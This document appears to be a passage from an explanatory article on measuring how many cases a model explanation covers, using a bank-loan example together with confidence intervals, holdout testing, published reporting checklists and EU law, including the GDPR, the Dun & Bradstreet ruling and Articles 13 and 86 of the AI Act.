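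The unit used to measure coverage matters if some people appear more than once. If each self-employed applicant applied three times with the same details and each salaried applicant applied once, the line would still be right for 35% of people, but for only 29% of applications. For a language model, the unit could be a prompt or a single answer, since the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the model gives its usual answer to each prompt 90% of the time, an explanation that always predicts the usual answer is right about the usual answer to every prompt, but about only 90% of individual answers.

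Random selection prevents the bank from testing the line mainly on applicants it happens to suit. The bank can still draw extra cases from a small group to measure coverage there more precisely, but it then has to weight each group's result by the group's real share of applicants. If it tested 100 applicants from each group and the line was right for 42 in one group and 19 in the other, the unweighted coverage would be 30.5%. The weighted coverage would be 0.7 × 42% + 0.3 × 19% ≈ 35%.

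The test should also use real cases if the claim is about real cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits how LIME and a common version of SHAP run the model on unrealistic inputs. Someone can train a model to discriminate on real data but not on unrealistic inputs, so that its explanations don't show the discrimination. A fidelity test on similar altered inputs could then confirm the misleading explanation.

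### What counts as right

An explanation can only be right about a case if it implies something about that case. The line 1.1*x* implies a score for every applicant, but a SHAP value implies nothing definite about other applicants. It doesn't even show what would happen if the same applicant earned more. Some published work claims that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by that feature's attribution, which Sarpong and Commey list as an unsupported claim. Anyone who reports the coverage of an attribution therefore has to state what readers should infer from the attribution, as the ExSum rules did for words.

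The fidelity measure can change the result as much as the population does. If the bank counted the line as right whenever it implied the correct decision, coverage would be 70% instead of 35%. The line has the same sign as the model's score for every salaried applicant and the opposite sign for every self-employed one. Sarpong and Commey report that a method ranked highest by one fidelity measure is often ranked lowest by another. A researcher who tries several measures and reports only the most flattering one can make a poor explanation look good.

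The tolerance has a similar effect. The table shows the coverage of two formulas among all 1,000 applicants.

| Tolerance | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1*x* | 0% | 7% | 35% | 62% | 88% | 95% |
| 2*x* | 70% | 71% | 74% | 78% | 85% | 90% |

On a graph of coverage against tolerance, a curve's height is the share of cases with an error no larger than the tolerance. The curve for 1.1*x* would start at zero, climb steeply and then level off. The curve for 2*x* would start at 70%, because 2*x* is exactly right for every salaried applicant, and rise slowly. The two would cross at a tolerance of about 1.7. If a curve is steep, the coverage figure depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. Publishing the whole curve lets readers choose their own tolerance.

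If there is room to report only one coverage figure, the tolerance should depend on how the explanation will be used. For example, if the bank sets interest rates by score, in bands one point wide, an error of 0.5 can put an applicant at most one band off.

Reports should give claimed coverage alongside verified coverage because the difference shows how often the explanation misleads people. If the bank offers 2*x* as an explanation for everyone, claimed coverage is 100% and verified coverage is 74%. If it offers 2*x* only for salaried applicants, both are 70%. Verified coverage is four percentage points lower in the second case, but the explanation is never wrong about the people it claims to cover. Those four points are self-employed applicants with incomes so close to average that 2*x* was nearly right by accident.

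Describing the failures is also useful, because two explanations with the same coverage can fail in very different ways. The average error of 1.1*x* is 0.72 for salaried applicants and 1.68 for self-employed ones. The line only understates the effect of income for salaried applicants, but for self-employed applicants it gets the direction wrong, since a higher income hurts them. An explanation with a limited scope can also leave a case unexplained without being wrong about it, so the report should count those cases separately.

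### How many cases to test

If the bank can run its model on all 1,000 applicants, it should, because that avoids sampling error. Sampling makes sense when the population includes future cases, or when each test takes a lot of time or money, for instance because people have to judge what a written explanation implies.

Seventy successes out of 200 don't mean that the true coverage is exactly 35%. A 95% *Wilson interval* contains every possible true coverage *c* for which the observed share, *p*, is within 1.96 standard errors of *c*. With *n* tested cases, one standard error is √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*). Solving for *c* gives the two limits:

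(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 200, the interval is (0.3596 ± 0.0668)/1.0192, or about 29% to 42%. If the bank repeated the test with many random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true coverage. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases.

Intervals for groups are wider because each group has fewer cases. In the bank's test, the interval is 34% to 50% for salaried applicants and 11% to 30% for self-employed ones. The two don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiments on bar exam predictions showed that such gaps also occur with real models. A group that makes up 5% of the population would contribute about ten of the 200 cases. If the line were right for two of them, the interval would run from 6% to 51%, and the bank would have to draw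 more cases from this group before saying much about it.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a researcher tests an explanation of a language model on 200 prompts, made by putting ten names into each of 20 sentence templates. For each template, the explanation is right about either all ten prompts or none of them. If it is right about seven templates, the coverage is again 70 of 200. But there are only 20 independent results, and the interval for seven out of 20 is 18% to 57%.

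An explanation that succeeds on every case in a small sample may still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails on 9.5% of all cases, the chance that 30 random cases include no failure is 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. So after 30 successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still almost 10%. Reducing this limit to 1% takes about 300 random cases without a failure. When there are no failures, a common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases, which gives approximately the same limit.

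Hand-picked cases don't support such a limit. The formula 2*x* is wrong about 26% of applicants, so the chance that it would be right for all 30 applicants in a random sample is roughly one in 8,000. If an employee instead picks 30 salaried applicants, the formula will be right for all of them. It would still be right for all 30 if self-employed applicants made up 90% of the population and it were wrong about every one of them. Like the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, hand-picked successes can show that an explanation sometimes works, but not how often.

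### Why the test needs new cases

Testing an explanation on the data used to build it can overstate its coverage. In an extreme case, the "explanation" is a list of 200 applicants and their scores, which is right about all 200 but implies nothing about anyone else. Regional explanations with many splits and local weights fitted to few cases have a milder form of the same problem.

An analyst who uses a set of cases to choose between explanations also needs a separate set to measure the chosen explanation's coverage. Suppose an analyst has 20 candidate rules, each of which is right for half the population, and tests them all on the same 30 random cases. If the rules succeed or fail independently of each other, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is right for 20 or more of the 30. Reporting that rule's coverage as 67% would overstate its true coverage of 50%, even though the analyst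 did not use the 30 cases to write any of the rules. The same applies when the analyst picks a tolerance, a neighbourhood width or the boundaries of a region after seeing the results.

### What published guidance leaves out

No published guidance discussed here includes everything in the bank's report. DFKI's catalogue counts any input with a valid result as covered, so the line 1.1*x* could score 100%. For rules, the catalogue allows a stricter version that counts only rules for the correct class. This is close to verified coverage if "correct" means the class the model predicted rather than the true one. For example-based explanations, an input can count as covered if it lies within a set distance of an example, whether or not the model treats the two alike. The catalogue's entry on coverage has no general fidelity standard and doesn't address sampling, uncertainty or subgroups.

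Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions of single predictions. It covers the model and its output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, how the method represents a missing feature, the sampling or path it uses, its mathematical guarantees, approximation error, sanity checks, fidelity and stability, and known failure modes. The bank's report omits several of these items, which would be essential for SHAP values. For example, the SHAP value of a self-employed applicant's income changed sign when the mix of applicants in the baseline changed.

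No item on the checklist concerns how many cases an attribution accounts for. In the worked example, a model predicts the probability that a borrower will default, and the attribution has an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the changes in output that the attribution implies and the actual changes when random noise is added to the input. This result measures fidelity for one borrower's record, and it could be much worse for the next borrower. The omission is reasonable for a checklist about explaining single predictions, but many readers will generalise from the example.

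*Context-Adaptive Inference* comes closest to what is needed, recommending that reports include how an explanation's neighbourhood is defined, how often local and global explanations disagree, and coverage, defined as the "fraction of test cases with acceptable local fit". Reporting disagreement would be very informative in the loan example, because the local slope has the opposite sign to the global one for all 300 self-employed applicants. The paper doesn't specify what fit is acceptable. Also, if every test case gets its own local explanation, the coverage figure describes the method, as DFKI's does, rather than how far any one explanation extends.

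The paper's own checklist, a few pages later, omits coverage. It includes the subset of data used, local R², sensitivity to random seeds and observed failures, but not the number of cases tested or results by subgroup, so a researcher could complete it using a handful of convenient cases.

### What European law requires

European Union law requires information about both single decisions and whole systems, but the provisions below don't mention coverage. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The main judgment interpreting this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

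A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

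This is a demand for an explanation that is right about one case. The bank couldn't meet it by giving the line 1.1*x* to a self-employed applicant with *x* = 1, because the line implies a score of 1.1 and the real score is −1. The bank could probably meet it by telling the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been average or lower, even if the same isn't true of anyone else.

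An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose the formula, the value of each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's score, so that she could check the explanation. That check would have amounted to a coverage test. Her own score couldn't confirm that the agency weighted the data equally, because many other formulas would produce the same number. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give her a right to such a list. It ruled that when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

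The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives individuals another right, set out in *Article 86* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. People can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, but only where EU law doesn't already provide it. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The most likely examples are decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, since the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based solely on automated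 processing.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, a separate provision, covers information about the system as a whole. Providers of high-risk systems must give the organisations that use them instructions covering accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, information that helps users interpret the output. "When appropriate", the instructions must also include the system's performance for specific groups. Because this requirement is about the model's performance, a provider could comply without measuring whether its explanations are equally good for each group. The instructions also go to the bank rather than to its applicants.

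Article 86 applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, postponed Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for the product-related systems under Annex I.

Article 86 is formally in force, but its practical effect is uncertain. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that keeps its current model unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, but its duties under the GDPR don't depend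 on these dates.

### Whether people need more than their own case

There is a good argument that a person affected by a decision needs only their own case explained. The Court says the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people give their view and contest the decision. A rejected applicant can do this with a correct account of what counted against them, regardless of how many other applicants it fits. A broader explanation could be worse for them, as 1.1*x* would be for anyone self-employed. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, likewise calls for explanations of decisions that affect people individually, so that they can challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken ones.

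An individual explanation can miss discrimination, because it describes one case and unequal treatment is a difference between cases. A self-employed applicant with *x* = 1 might learn that a lower income would have led to approval. That would seem strange, but it wouldn't reveal that the bank approves every salaried person with the same income. An explanation that mentioned the type of employment would reveal this, just as explanations that named race helped people notice unfair predictions about reoffending. But a model can also disadvantage a group through features that correlate with group membership, and then the individual explanations may never mention the group.

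Comparing cases may not reveal the problem either. The bank approves exactly half of its salaried applicants and exactly half of its self-employed ones, so approval rates by group would suggest equal treatment. The difference appears only when applicants with similar incomes are compared. Among those with above-average incomes, the bank approves all the salaried applicants and none of the self-employed. Reporting the coverage of 1.1*x* by group and describing its failures would have pointed to this difference.

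The applicant needs an explanation that is right about their own case, but someone also has to check many cases to find out whether the bank treats groups differently. Under the amended AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can request documentation from the authorities that supervise AI systems, which can obtain it from the provider or the organisation using the system. A report of coverage for each group would be a useful part of that documentation. If the supervising authority could draw its own random cases and repeat the test, the report would also provide some of the check that the expert in the Austrian case wanted, without giving one applicant everyone else's scores.
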